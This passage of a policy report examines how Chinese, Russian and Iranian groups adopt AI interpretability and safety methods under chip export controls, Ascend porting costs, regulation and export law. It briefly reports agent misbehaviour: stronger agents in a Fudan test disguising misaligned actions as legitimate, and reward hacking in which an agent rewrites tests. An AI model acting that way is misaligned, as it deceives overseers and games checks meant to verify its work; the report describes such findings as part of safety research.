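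The rules also make interpretability look rarer than it is. In 2024 it made up a much smaller share of the papers than other research directions did. One reason, according to Concordia, is that much interpretability research uses small models, and its database excludes those papers. A hardware delay would also produce a small share, since interpretability needs more from the chip than most evaluations do. Some Chinese groups were already working with the activations of language models. The report describes Peking University researchers who used them to decode what a model represented about people's beliefs.

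The July 2026 report identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. According to EconoTimes, Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one paper in ten. The 2024 report found 11 groups, counting only those with a senior researcher who had at least three frontier safety papers. University groups usually study open-weight models small enough to run on a few older GPUs, so their work is weak evidence of how a company with a trillion-parameter model on Ascend would fare.

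### From the first paper to the first Chinese version

An adoption lag is the time between a method's first publication and its first documented use by another group or on another hardware stack. Lags for individual methods are more informative than paper counts, but the evidence covers only a few methods. "Unknown" in this table means no confirmed date, though people may well be using the method.

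| Method | First publication | Earliest Chinese use found | Lag | First use on a Chinese chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | September 2023 | February 2024 | 5 months | Unknown |
| Transcoders | April 2024 | May 2024 | 1 month | Unknown |
| TopK SAEs | June 2024 | October 2024 | 4 months | Unknown |
| JumpReLU SAEs | July 2024 | October 2024 | 3 months | Unknown |
| Open SAEs for every layer of a model | August 2024 | October 2024 | 2 months | Unknown |
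| Crosscoders | October 2024 | September 2025 | 11 months | Unknown |
| Cross-layer transcoders | March 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Automated auditing agents | July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The lag for SAEs depends on what counts as the start and the end. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* came out in September 2023, and Llama Scope, the best-known Chinese SAE project, followed 13 months later. But members of the same Chinese group had already published a paper in February 2024 that used SAEs on a small model trained to play the board game Othello, so the first Chinese use came after five months at most. Sharkey and colleagues had described SAEs in an informal post in December 2022, and counting from that post makes the lag to the Othello paper 14 months.

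Transcoders show that a lag of about a month means little. The Chinese group published a paper on them in May 2024, a month before Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda published theirs, but the Western team had already posted an early account of its work online at the end of April. The two teams seem to have developed the idea at about the same time, rather than one adopting it from the other.

Every Chinese date in the table comes from one group, OpenMOSS. The table therefore shows how fast a strong university group can move, and a typical Chinese laboratory may take much longer. EleutherAI, an open research group, provides a rough Western comparison for TopK SAEs, which OpenAI introduced. It released its own software for training them in the summer of 2024, so OpenMOSS was at most a few months behind.

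The unknown entry for cross-layer transcoders is a pity, because they would make a better test of hardware than ordinary SAEs. Anthropic used them in March 2025 to build attribution graphs. A feature in one layer helps to predict the output of that layer and every later one, so it needs a separate set of decoder parameters for each. A model with 32 layers needs

$$32 + 31 + \dots + 1 = \frac{32 \times 33}{2} = 528$$

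decoders instead of 32. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 features per layer, each decoder has 134 million parameters. The whole transcoder has about 75 billion, compared with 8.6 billion for 32 ordinary ones. Training it at 16 bytes per parameter takes about 1.2 terabytes of memory, or 19 Ascend 910Bs before counting activations. At that size a team depends on fast communication between chips and can't simply use an old GPU in the corner of the laboratory.

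Automated auditing is at the other extreme. Anthropic described auditing agents in July 2025 and released an open-source tool, Petri, that October. Petri has one model hold conversations with another and look for bad behaviour. It builds on Inspect and exchanges only text with the model under test, so a Chinese team could use it on a model running on any chip. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a related system from Fudan University, AutoControl Arena, which automatically builds test environments for agents. Python code runs the files and databases to keep them consistent, and a language model writes the dialogue. The Fudan team found that weaker agents tended to cause harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised misaligned actions as legitimate. AutoControl Arena appeared by spring 2026, but it isn't a Chinese version of Petri, so its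 date can't be used for the missing one.

### Llama Scope

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained SAEs for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They work at Fudan University, the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The model has 32 layers, and the team chose four places in each: the residual stream, the output of the attention layer, the output of the MLP (the part of each layer that processes tokens separately), and a transcoder for the MLP. With two sizes of SAE for each place, this gives

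$$32 \times 4 \times 2 = 256$$

The team adapted the American methods. It trained with OpenAI's TopK rule but started with 4,096 active features and reduced the number to 50 over the first tenth of the run. Without this step, the features stayed inactive for about a third of the training. After training, the team converted the SAEs to DeepMind's JumpReLU rule, which had been public for only three months. The TopK SAEs reconstructed the activations at least as well as older designs, with about 50 active features per token instead of about 150.

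He et al. also had trouble reproducing OpenAI's method, a problem unrelated to changing chips. When they trained TopK SAEs as OpenAI had described, to compare them with their own version, the results were clearly worse. They suspected bugs in their implementation and left the problem for later. Reproducing a published method can take time on any hardware, so some of the delay on Ascend would come from this rather than from porting.

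The paper names only one accelerator, the NVIDIA A100, and states that a single A100 is enough to train SAEs on a model with 8 billion parameters because the software doesn't store the activations. The United States had cut off sales of the A100 to China two years earlier, but chips already in China kept working. The earliest SAEs needed even less computing power. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, one training run took under an hour on a single NVIDIA A40.

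Llama Scope relied on an American chip and a model from Meta. It also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe the features and score how clear they were, even though OpenAI was already blocking API traffic from mainland China. In a manual check, about 10% of the features had no recognisable meaning.

The SAEs, trained on the base Llama model, also worked on the chat version. Replacing the activations in one middle layer with the SAE's reconstruction raised the base model's loss by 0.162 and the chat model's by 0.090. The smaller rise doesn't show that the SAE fits the chat model better, because the same reconstruction error may raise loss less on chat text. If an SAE still works after post-training, other researchers need far less hardware because they can use it instead of training their own.

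### Qwen-Scope

Alibaba's Qwen team published *Qwen-Scope* in May 2026. It contains 14 groups of SAEs for seven of the company's models, the largest of which has 35 billion parameters. Each group has one SAE per layer, for a total of 544 based on the models' layer counts.

| | Llama Scope | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2024 | May 2026 |
| Models | 1 | 7 |
| SAEs | 256 | 544 |
| Places in each layer | 4 | 1 (residual stream) |
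| Features per SAE | 33,000 or 131,000 | 33,000 to 131,000 |
| Parameters in all the SAEs | About 172 billion | About 254 billion |
| Training text | Public (SlimPajama) | Alibaba's own |
| Chip named for training | NVIDIA A100 | None |

A year and a half before Alibaba's release, a Fudan University group had produced SAEs with two-thirds as many parameters in total, calculated from the published sizes. Alibaba has far more computing power than Fudan, so a shortage of chips is unlikely to explain its later release. More likely, releasing interpretability tools wasn't a priority. Alibaba may have had SAEs for internal use long before it published any.

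Alibaba does not name the hardware in its account of training the Qwen-Scope SAEs. The company uses NVIDIA chips and also designs its own accelerators, so it could have trained the SAEs on either. If it used its own chips, Qwen-Scope would be an important example of interpretability on a Chinese stack, but outsiders could not tell that from the account.

Alibaba may have been interested partly because some of the applications fix faults that annoy customers. In one example, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team found that a feature for Chinese text was very active, and suppressing it while the model wrote removed the Chinese. The team also used features during post-training to reduce such language mixing and to stop models from repeating themselves endlessly.

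Other applications are closer to safety. To detect toxic text, the team measured how often each feature f became active on toxic and on clean examples:

$$\Delta_f = P(f \text{ active} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(f \text{ active} \mid \text{clean})$$

It picked at most ten features with the largest differences and flagged a text if any of them became active. The team used 4,000 examples per language to choose features and 1,000 others to test them. On English text, this rule scored above 0.90 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Features found in English also worked in many of the 12 other languages, especially in the larger of the two models tested. Toxic language is a much easier target than deception or help with a weapon. But the method needs only a forward pass and a hook, so porting it to Ascend should be fairly simple.

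The team also used SAEs to compare benchmarks without scoring any models. If two benchmarks activate the same features, they probably test similar abilities. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and MATH is a harder set. About 63% of the features active on GSM8K were also active on MATH, but only 10% of MATH's features were active on GSM8K. An evaluator with little computing time could use such comparisons to drop redundant tests.

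Outside researchers can use Alibaba's Qwen-Scope sparse autoencoders (SAEs) but can't repeat the training, because Alibaba hasn't released the training text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2026) describes a set of SAEs, trained on the public text collection FineWeb-Edu, for the chat versions of Qwen3. This set also covers attention and MLP outputs, which Qwen-Scope leaves out.

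### Methods that travel out of China

Methods move in both directions between the United States and China, so a delay in China doesn't mean that it is always behind. The US-based website Neuronpedia hosts Alibaba's SAEs, and its *Qwen Scope* page lets anyone browse the features of a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters. Visitors can't yet run their own text through the model there because the site hasn't turned that function on. A researcher in California can use the page to study a Chinese model without knowing which chips Alibaba used.

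Researchers in China and Hong Kong also extend methods to new kinds of model. *DLM-Scope*, by Wang, Jiang and colleagues, presents the first sparse autoencoder (SAE) framework for diffusion language models, which fill in many words of a text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Two of the senior authors, Lingpeng Kong and Difan Zou, work at the University of Hong Kong. Replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction usually makes an ordinary language model's predictions worse, but in the early layers of diffusion models it sometimes improved them. Western groups that want to use this work will also face a delay in adopting it.

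Shanghai AI Laboratory built versions of AgentDoG, its set of guard models for AI agents, on both a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen, and an American one, Meta's Llama. It released them openly with a test set of 500 agent records checked by people. The guards flag unsafe behaviour and identify where the risk came from and how the agent failed.

### Which chips researchers name

The hardware used in published papers would show whether fast Chinese adoption is good evidence of porting. The investment firm Air Street Capital publishes a compute index alongside its yearly State of AI Report. The index counts the AI papers that mention each type of chip, and NVIDIA's chips have appeared in far more papers than those of all its rivals combined. But the index covers all AI research and doesn't separate out safety papers by Chinese authors.

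A count of chip names also leaves out papers that don't name their hardware, and it doesn't separate papers that used Ascend from those that only discussed it. A team that used an online service may not know what chip the model ran on.

Too few Chinese safety projects have made their hardware public to calculate what percentage use Chinese chips. Llama Scope names an NVIDIA chip, and Peking University's safe-rlhf library was written for NVIDIA GPUs. DeepSeek-R1-Safe used Ascend chips, but it was a project of Huawei, which makes them. No independent Chinese safety group in this sample reports its main results on a Chinese chip.

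This fits with what practitioners told Graylin and colleagues, that frontier training still relies largely on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in other countries. They also said that adapting models to Chinese chips was an extra burden on top of the shortage of computing power. If most safety researchers in China also use NVIDIA chips, the short lags in the table mean that the software spread to another country but still ran on NVIDIA's stack.

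### Separating the chip from the country

To measure the effect of hardware, researchers would have to compare lags on Ascend and NVIDIA chips within China. Let T be the time from a method's first publication to its first working use. The lag on Ascend can then be split into three parts:

$$T_{\text{China, Ascend}} = T_{\text{US, NVIDIA}} + (T_{\text{China, NVIDIA}} - T_{\text{US, NVIDIA}}) + (T_{\text{China, Ascend}} - T_{\text{China, NVIDIA}})$$

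Comparing an American team on NVIDIA chips with a Chinese team on Ascend chips mixes the effect of the country with the effect of the chip. The effect of the country includes differences in language, funding, law and access to foreign services.

The data on SAEs are too vague to calculate the chip's effect on the delay precisely. The first Chinese use of SAEs on an NVIDIA chip probably came five months after the 2023 paper, with the Othello model, and certainly by the 13th month, with Llama Scope. OpenMOSS added its Ascend installation option between October 2024 and September 2025, 13 to 24 months after the paper. If the option counts as the first use on Ascend, the chip's effect is between zero and 19 months. But the option doesn't prove that anyone used SAEs on Ascend then, so even this wide range could be wrong.

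Short delays are also hard to see. One final version of vLLM Ascend came out 49 days after the vLLM release it was based on, which is most of the gap between the first Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. A team waiting for Ascend software could easily lose two months, and a table of a few dates rounded to the month wouldn't show it.

Delays also depend on what developers choose to work on. OpenMOSS had access to an A100, so it had little reason to hurry with Ascend. A long lag on Ascend might therefore mean that nobody tried, and a short one might mean that Huawei paid for the work. DeepMind, for example, published SAEs trained on TPUs in August 2024, 11 months after the 2023 paper, but it had Google's engineers and chips at hand and didn't need to buy from NVIDIA.

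A direct experiment would avoid most of these problems. One Chinese team would port several new methods, chosen in advance, to both NVIDIA and Ascend chips. It would start with Ascend for half the methods, because the second port benefits from what the team learned on the first. For each port, it would record the engineers' hours and the date when the results passed a check against a CPU. The methods should range from a text benchmark to a cross-layer transcoder, to show whether the delay grows with the demands on the chip.

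The team would also have to report its failures. If it left them out, only the easy ports would remain and the average delay would look too short. A method that still didn't work after 12 months should count as a delay of more than 12 months. The same rule applies to published work. If nobody had trained a cross-layer transcoder on Ascend by December 2026, the lag would be at least 20 months.

If DeepSeek moves the training of its flagship model to Ascend in 2027, outsiders could compare how quickly it adopts new safety methods before and after the move. They would have to account for other changes over the same period, including AI agents that make porting easier. They would also need DeepSeek to publish much more about its safety work than Chinese companies usually do.

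### Russia and Iran

Sanctions and export controls also restrict Russian and Iranian purchases of advanced chips. Neither country makes an accelerator comparable to Ascend in scale or software, so researchers there mostly have to use whatever NVIDIA chips they can get. Their work can show how a shortage affects safety research, but very little about porting. Russia has published a modest amount of interpretability work, and Iran apparently little. There is no obvious counterpart to Concordia's database for either country, so the following papers are examples, not a count.

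Russian researchers have also used SAEs, although the earlier of the two examples here came a year after OpenMOSS's first SAE paper. In February 2025, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, mostly at the Russian company T-Tech, published *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. They traced how features change from one layer to the next and used the results for steering. They used Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, released six months earlier, so they did not have to train their own.

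A month later, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, several of them at the Moscow institute AIRI, published *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They used SAEs, an American method, to look for features connected with reasoning in a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and strengthened those features to change how the model reasoned. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released the model, which was based on Meta's Llama, only two months before.

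The clearest Iranian example, *GlobEnc*, is older. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues at universities and an institute in Iran published it in 2022. *GlobEnc* estimates how much each word of an input contributes to the output of models such as Google's BERT, and it builds on a Japanese method from about eight months earlier. BERT's standard version has only 110 million parameters, so an ordinary gaming GPU can run it. Iranian work on SAEs or attribution graphs for large language models is much harder to find. Scarce chips could explain this, but so could the emigration of researchers, a lack of funding and limited access to foreign services.

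## Scarce compute, engineering time and export rules

Chinese laboratories may be slow to adopt safety methods because they have too few chips, their engineers are busy, export law makes some kinds of sharing risky, and Chinese regulators ask mainly for control over content. Most of these problems would remain even if every safety tool ran perfectly on Ascend, though from outside they look like incompatible hardware.

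### Would more chips mean more safety testing?

Several people told Graylin at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that US restrictions can make Chinese models less safe by leaving laboratories fewer resources for testing. Some of them argued that if Washington cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power.

They had an obvious interest in making this argument. Graylin and colleagues also report that export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main grievance in Shanghai, and that the most common request was for Washington to take companies off its lists. An appeal to safety is a good way to present that request to an American visitor. The argument could still be right, depending on what laboratories would do with extra chips.

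Many safety tests need little computing power. The agent evaluation costed earlier, with 500 long runs, took about five hours on one server. If the server has eight chips, that is 40 chip-hours. A laboratory with 10,000 chips that reserved 1% of them for safety would have

$$100 \times 24 \times 30 = 72{,}000 \text{ chip-hours a month}$$

or enough for 1,800 such evaluations. Large models need more chips and thorough testers make many more attempts, but at a hundred times the cost the laboratory could still run 18 a month. Scarcity is a better explanation for weak safety training. Reinforcement learning against jailbreaks takes many more chip-hours, and it competes for the same chips as reinforcement learning for coding and maths.

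Chinese laboratories that received extra chips would probably use them to serve customers and train new models before using them for safety work. Graylin found that text services earn these laboratories little at home, so the laboratories increasingly depend on foreign customers for growth. Serving those customers takes chips. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* describes start-ups that struggle to serve users and train their next model at the same time.

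American experience also gives little reason to expect safety teams to get a fixed share of computing power. OpenAI, which had far more chips than any Chinese start-up, promised in 2023 to give a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported the following year, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received it.

The H200 shipments to ByteDance and Tencent could help show whether scarce compute held back the two companies' safety testing. If it did, they should now start to publish more and better tests than rivals that received no H200s. Neither company seems to have disclosed how much of the new capacity goes to safety.

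The shortage is also worse for some organisations than for others. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a repost of a Fortune commentary, puts the value of restricted NVIDIA chips now held by Chinese companies and the Chinese military at $10 billion. If that is roughly right, some organisations have much more computing power than one would expect from the export rules. They are unlikely to publish safety papers that name the chips.

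### Engineers with other work to do

Graylin counts engineering time as part of the burden of scarcity. Adapting a large model to Chinese chips takes engineers who understand both the model and the kernels, and few do. As a hypothetical example, suppose a laboratory has 20 such engineers, and each new model occupies 12 of them for two months before it runs well on Ascend. Three models a year would take 72 of the team's 240 person-months, or 30%. Such a team might well never find time to add hooks for a safety monitor.

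Hardware can also delay safety tools indirectly, through a shortage of engineers. A tool that needs no changes might still have to wait for an engineer. Unlike a missing kernel, this shortage delays all work that needs an engineer, on any chip. AI agents that write kernels should reduce both problems.

In the same conference report, Triolo expects Moonshot and Alibaba to keep training their flagship models on NVIDIA chips for as long as they can get them, partly because their researchers are more productive on them. He thinks inference, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning will move to Ascend first. Laboratories do most of their safety training during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so they may have to port it years before the initial training. He also thinks Zhipu could maintain selected models on both stacks, which would mean checking each model's safety behaviour twice.

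### Safety as a compliance task

A second finding in the conference report is in tension with the first. Graylin concludes that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, which they already find burdensome, and not as a research priority of their own. If that is right, a laboratory with more chips would meet the same rules more easily and use the remaining chips for its products.

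Concordia AI's briefings from September and October 2026 suggest that "compliance" is a bit too sweeping. They covered a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, curbs on offensive hacking by Moonshot's Kimi, and DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, where an agent finds a way to score well without doing its task. Companies have commercial reasons for some of this work. A customer who pays for working code doesn't want an agent that rewrites the tests, so DeepSeek would have to deal with reward hacking even if nobody there worried about safety.

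Chinese laboratories publish hardly any figures on staff or spending. Concordia's briefing of October 15 reported a new safety department at ByteDance and discussed funding for AI safety. A new department means that someone has a budget and a formal role, which many companies don't offer. But ByteDance also runs some of the world's largest video apps, so the department could spend most of its time on content moderation. It would be more useful to know how many of its staff study dangerous AI abilities, how many chips they can use, and whether they can delay a release.

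Outside funding is just as hard to trace. EconoTimes, reporting on Concordia's July study, said independent funding for safety research in China remained unclear. University groups with a few NVIDIA chips have still produced most of the interpretability work described earlier, so a modest grant for salaries might help such research more than a shipment of H200s would.

### What Chinese regulators ask for

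Under rules from 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must register its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes registration as a condition of survival for developers and a way to enforce content standards.

The technical requirements come from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. Its February 2024 document lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must keep at least 2,000 test questions, along with 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. An assessor draws at least 300 questions from each of the last two sets, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard based on the document took effect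 in November 2025.

A laboratory can do all of this with text. Keyword filters, refusal training and guard models help a model pass. A sparse autoencoder might help engineers find out why a model failed, but the application doesn't require one. So a Chinese company could have an excellent Ascend port of TransformerLens and no reason to use it. The rule against refusing harmless questions is a good one, and it covers a side effect that is missing from the published results for DeepSeek-R1-Safe.

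People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Regulators pay comparatively little attention to biological, chemical or nuclear misuse. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so officials and foreign researchers can easily agree on a sentence and mean different things by it. In a report covered by *AI Safety in China #24*, the think tank CAICT acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI, but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

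Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026) discusses how China's safety community had shifted its focus from bias and deepfakes towards weapons and loss of control. Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, that he was hearing more about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. By September, according to Concordia's briefings, the Chinese AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks.

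A regulator's warning doesn't yet oblige anyone to act. If registration began to require a test for deception, for example, companies would need the tools within months and would find a way to run them on whatever chips they had.

### American rules on open-source code

US export law mostly does not restrict publishing code that helps a tool run on Huawei's Ascend chips. A foreign maintainer might reasonably worry that it does, because Huawei has been on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, since 2019. Under section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, software counts as published once its owner makes it available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. The regulations do not cover published software, except for some encryption code, which has special rules. Anyone can therefore post an interpretability library on GitHub, and Huawei's engineers can download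 it.

The exemption covers published code but not all private technical help. An American developer who emails Huawei an unpublished patch, or explains unpublished technical details on a private call, may need a licence. Discussing a bug in a public GitHub thread is much safer. Maintainers therefore have a reason to keep all work with Huawei public, which is how most open-source projects operate anyway.

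The same reasoning applies to models. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model's parameters once they publish them, so export controls have to act elsewhere. Closed models are easier to restrict. In early June 2026 the Commerce Department put controls on Anthropic's latest models because of their hacking abilities, then lifted the controls within about a month (FDD, *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector*, 2026). While such controls last, foreign evaluators could lose access to the models that most need testing.

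### The warning about Ascend chips

Using the chips is a different matter from publishing code for them. On May 13, 2025, BIS issued guidance about advanced chips from Chinese companies and named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. Its reasoning has three steps:

1. Companies have probably designed these chips with American software, or made them with American equipment, or both.
2. That would have required a US licence, which Huawei and its suppliers probably didn't have. BIS therefore presumes a violation.
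3. General Prohibition 10, a much older rule, forbids people to buy, sell, use or service an item if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. The guidance puts everyone on notice.

BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. It soon replaced this with a milder warning about the risks, but the guidance still listed prison, fines and the loss of export privileges as possible penalties.

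The one exception was that BIS did not intend to pursue people who obtained a chip solely to analyse its technical capabilities, for example by taking it apart. Timing a matrix multiplication to measure an Ascend 910C's speed might qualify. Running a safety library's test suite every night so that Chinese users can rely on the library probably wouldn't, because the purpose is to support the software.

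It is unclear whether BIS would enforce the guidance against a software maintainer today. The guidance interprets General Prohibition 10, so the repeal of the diffusion framework doesn't affect it. Even if BIS withdrew the guidance, the prohibition would remain. The guidance named chips as examples, so the presumption probably extends to the newer Ascend 950.

There is little evidence on how much the guidance deters people. Few Western interpretability libraries test on Ascend, but few did before May 2025 either, and most of their maintainers have never had access to the chip. Chinese contributors can run the tests and post the results, as they do for vLLM's Ascend plug-in, which is in the same GitHub organization as vLLM. A US maintainer can then read the public logs without using an Ascend chip. The guidance probably deters universities and companies more when their lawyers have to approve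 renting an Ascend server, and few safety projects are important enough to their institutions to get that approval.

International companies have to consider Chinese law too. A week after the guidance, China's commerce ministry warned that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the American measures might violate China's law against foreign sanctions. A company with offices in both countries could therefore face legal risk whether it used Ascend chips or publicly refused to. The easiest course for its lawyers is to avoid both starting a project on the chips and adopting a policy about them.

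### China's draft controls on exporting AI

China has also begun to control technology exports. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of banned or restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Twenty-three of them involve AI: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministries took comments until November 15. In the meantime, exporters of any listed technology have to register the recipient, country, purpose and expected value before exporting.

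Reports in July had suggested harsher rules. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) recalls that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Laboratory leaders had told Graylin that they felt no pressure to close their models. He wondered whether they did not know about the plan or whether it was narrower than it sounded. The October draft fits the second explanation better.

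The ministry's spokesperson explained in a Q&A how the draft would treat different ways of sharing a model. The last column of this table is an inference about how each would affect safety research abroad.

| Way of sharing | Treatment in the draft | Consequence for foreign safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Access through an API, website or app | Outside the model controls | Text-based evaluations continue |
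| Technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Outside the controls | Work on existing open-weight models continues |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence | New models for interpretability, after some paperwork |
| Joint research using foreign resources | Automatic licence | Shared projects remain possible |
| Restricted model installed locally abroad | Counts as an export, with easier terms for lower-risk cases such as the developer's own cloud | Private copies for outside testers may need a full licence |
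| AI that generates and mutates malicious code by itself | Export ban | Some tools for testing cyberattacks could be caught |

The spokesperson described the automatic licences as close to immediate. On October 22, six days after the proposal, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained rights to open-source releases and overseas licensing. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) relays the announcement, which the two companies had not confirmed. Concordia's October 29 briefing concluded in its title that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

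Training data could be a bigger obstacle to exporting a model than the model's size. According to the same CCTV-affiliated account, the rules would ban the export of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data". These are legal categories for information that could affect national security, the economy or the public interest. Chinese laboratories rarely publish their training text, so if a company stopped releasing its best model, outsiders might not be able to tell whether the reason was data law, commerce or safety.

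DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft limits would also cover chip design and large-scale computing clusters. A Huawei engineer could presumably publish a new kernel under the automatic licence for open-source AI technology, but unpublished advice on how to build a large cluster abroad might require more than that licence.

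For foreign researchers, the important distinction is between access to a model's text and access to its parameters. The draft doesn't restrict API access, which is enough for most evaluations but not for interpretability. If Beijing later tightened the automatic licence and changed nothing else, Chinese models would remain on sale around the world, but foreign researchers could no longer do interpretability research on new ones. In her Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke makes the general point that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply of open models but has made clear that it can.

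Washington might cut off that supply first. A Reuters story carried by CTV News, *As AI grows more powerful, a US China feud threatens safety efforts*, mentions reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* argues for restrictions, partly because Chinese models went along with romance and investment scams that comparable American models nearly always refused. It concedes that users can inspect open-weight models and run them entirely on American hardware, but argues that this isn't enough protection. A ban without a research exemption would make it harder to repeat the kind of test the argument relies on.

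### The dispute over chip controls

Supporters of the chip controls think the policy is working as intended if Huawei's chips are two generations behind and Chinese engineers spend months tuning models for them. Graylin mentions congressional projections that China will make a chip equal to the H200 in 2028, which supporters take as a sign that the controls are slowing China down. They can accept that some safety tools reach Ascend late, because they expect the models there to be weaker and therefore less dangerous.

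The strength of this argument depends on who uses the time and for what. A two-year delay helps if American laboratories and governments use it to develop better safeguards and share them, but much less if the leading companies just race each other. A model two generations behind the best one in 2026 can still find software vulnerabilities, so it also needs testing.

Critics reply that Chinese companies have learned to do without American chips because of the controls. They train in foreign data centres, link many weak chips together and get more out of each calculation. Once a laboratory has paid for a working Ascend system, it has little reason to abandon it if Washington relaxes the controls. Lawfare's article on registration adds that tighter controls strengthen Beijing's hold over how models behave, which American enforcement can't reach. This is plausible because a company that loses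 foreign suppliers and customers depends more on the regulator that controls its home market.

If the critics are right, Chinese groups should increasingly write safety tools for Ascend first and leave the NVIDIA version to others, and the two countries' test results should become harder to compare. If supporters are right, the extra work should slow the development of powerful Chinese models more than it slows safety research on them, since many safety tests need few chips. The growing output of small university groups seems to fit the second prediction, though that growth has many other causes.

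There are only hints of a separate ecosystem so far. DeepSeek's new Ascend software works with both stacks, and OpenMOSS still exchanges sparse autoencoders with American tools. Code can stay shared long after the hardware has split, as long as people on both sides want to use it.

Chip scarcity has also given interpretability researchers abroad more open-weight models to study, which neither camp seems to have intended. Tech Policy Press lists the difficulty of serving users with few chips as one reason Chinese companies give their models away, since other people then supply the computing power. A Chinese laboratory with plenty of chips might find it more profitable to keep its parameters private, which would leave foreign safety researchers with fewer models to study.

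The critics' fears about cooperation have come true only in part. Analysts told Reuters that accusations about chips and models could jeopardise the talks planned for September 2026. The talks went ahead, and AsiaOne reports that in September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. They had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. The chip dispute didn't prevent these steps, though none of them obliges a laboratory to share a test.

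People in Shanghai repeatedly expressed distrust of the United States. Several, unprompted by Graylin, supported an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but doubted that Washington would keep its side of an agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives a more mundane explanation for failed cooperation. Political leaders may agree to work together, but nothing follows unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise the next step. Senior American officials also change with each administration, and selling China more chips would solve neither problem.

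Graylin concludes that the controls do real harm to Chinese laboratories but bring diminishing returns, because the workarounds are now permanent. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, Rhodium Group describes a US choice between bargaining with China over technology and enforcing the controls strictly, and considers something in between more likely. That middle path may be the most awkward for toolmakers, because Chinese teams would have enough NVIDIA chips to make porting tools to Ascend seem optional but couldn't be sure of having any the next year.

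### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Other countries may also end up with Chinese chips. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Graylin lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Serbia and Brazil among the reported founders. No major Western democracy joined. Xi Jinping had earlier described WAICO's purpose as cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, according to *AI Safety in China #23*.

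Founding members have different reasons to want Ascend chips. Russia can't legally buy leading American chips. Indonesia and Brazil could buy them fairly freely until the US rule of November 2026. That rule exempts American-owned buyers, so an American cloud company in Jakarta may be able to buy them more easily than an Indonesian university. China's draft export rules, by contrast, would give extra help to technology exports that members need for training, shared technology and common rules.

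The practical offer is still small. Xi announced 5,000 AI training places for people from developing countries over five years. Even if all of them went to the 29 founding countries, each would get about 34 a year. China also can't yet make enough advanced chips for its own laboratories, so large exports of Ascend clusters seem unlikely in the next year or two. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, doubts that the organisation will gain much influence and points to a series of Chinese-led cooperation platforms that produced no results.

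Models and standards can spread without chips. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that open-weight models widen the market for Chinese chips and carry Chinese technical standards to developing countries. A ministry that downloads Qwen can run it on NVIDIA hardware and later buy an Ascend server that the seller has already tested with Qwen. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, warns that the information controls built into Chinese models spread with them. A safety evaluation imported from China could reflect the same priorities, with many questions about forbidden content and few about deception or biological weapons.

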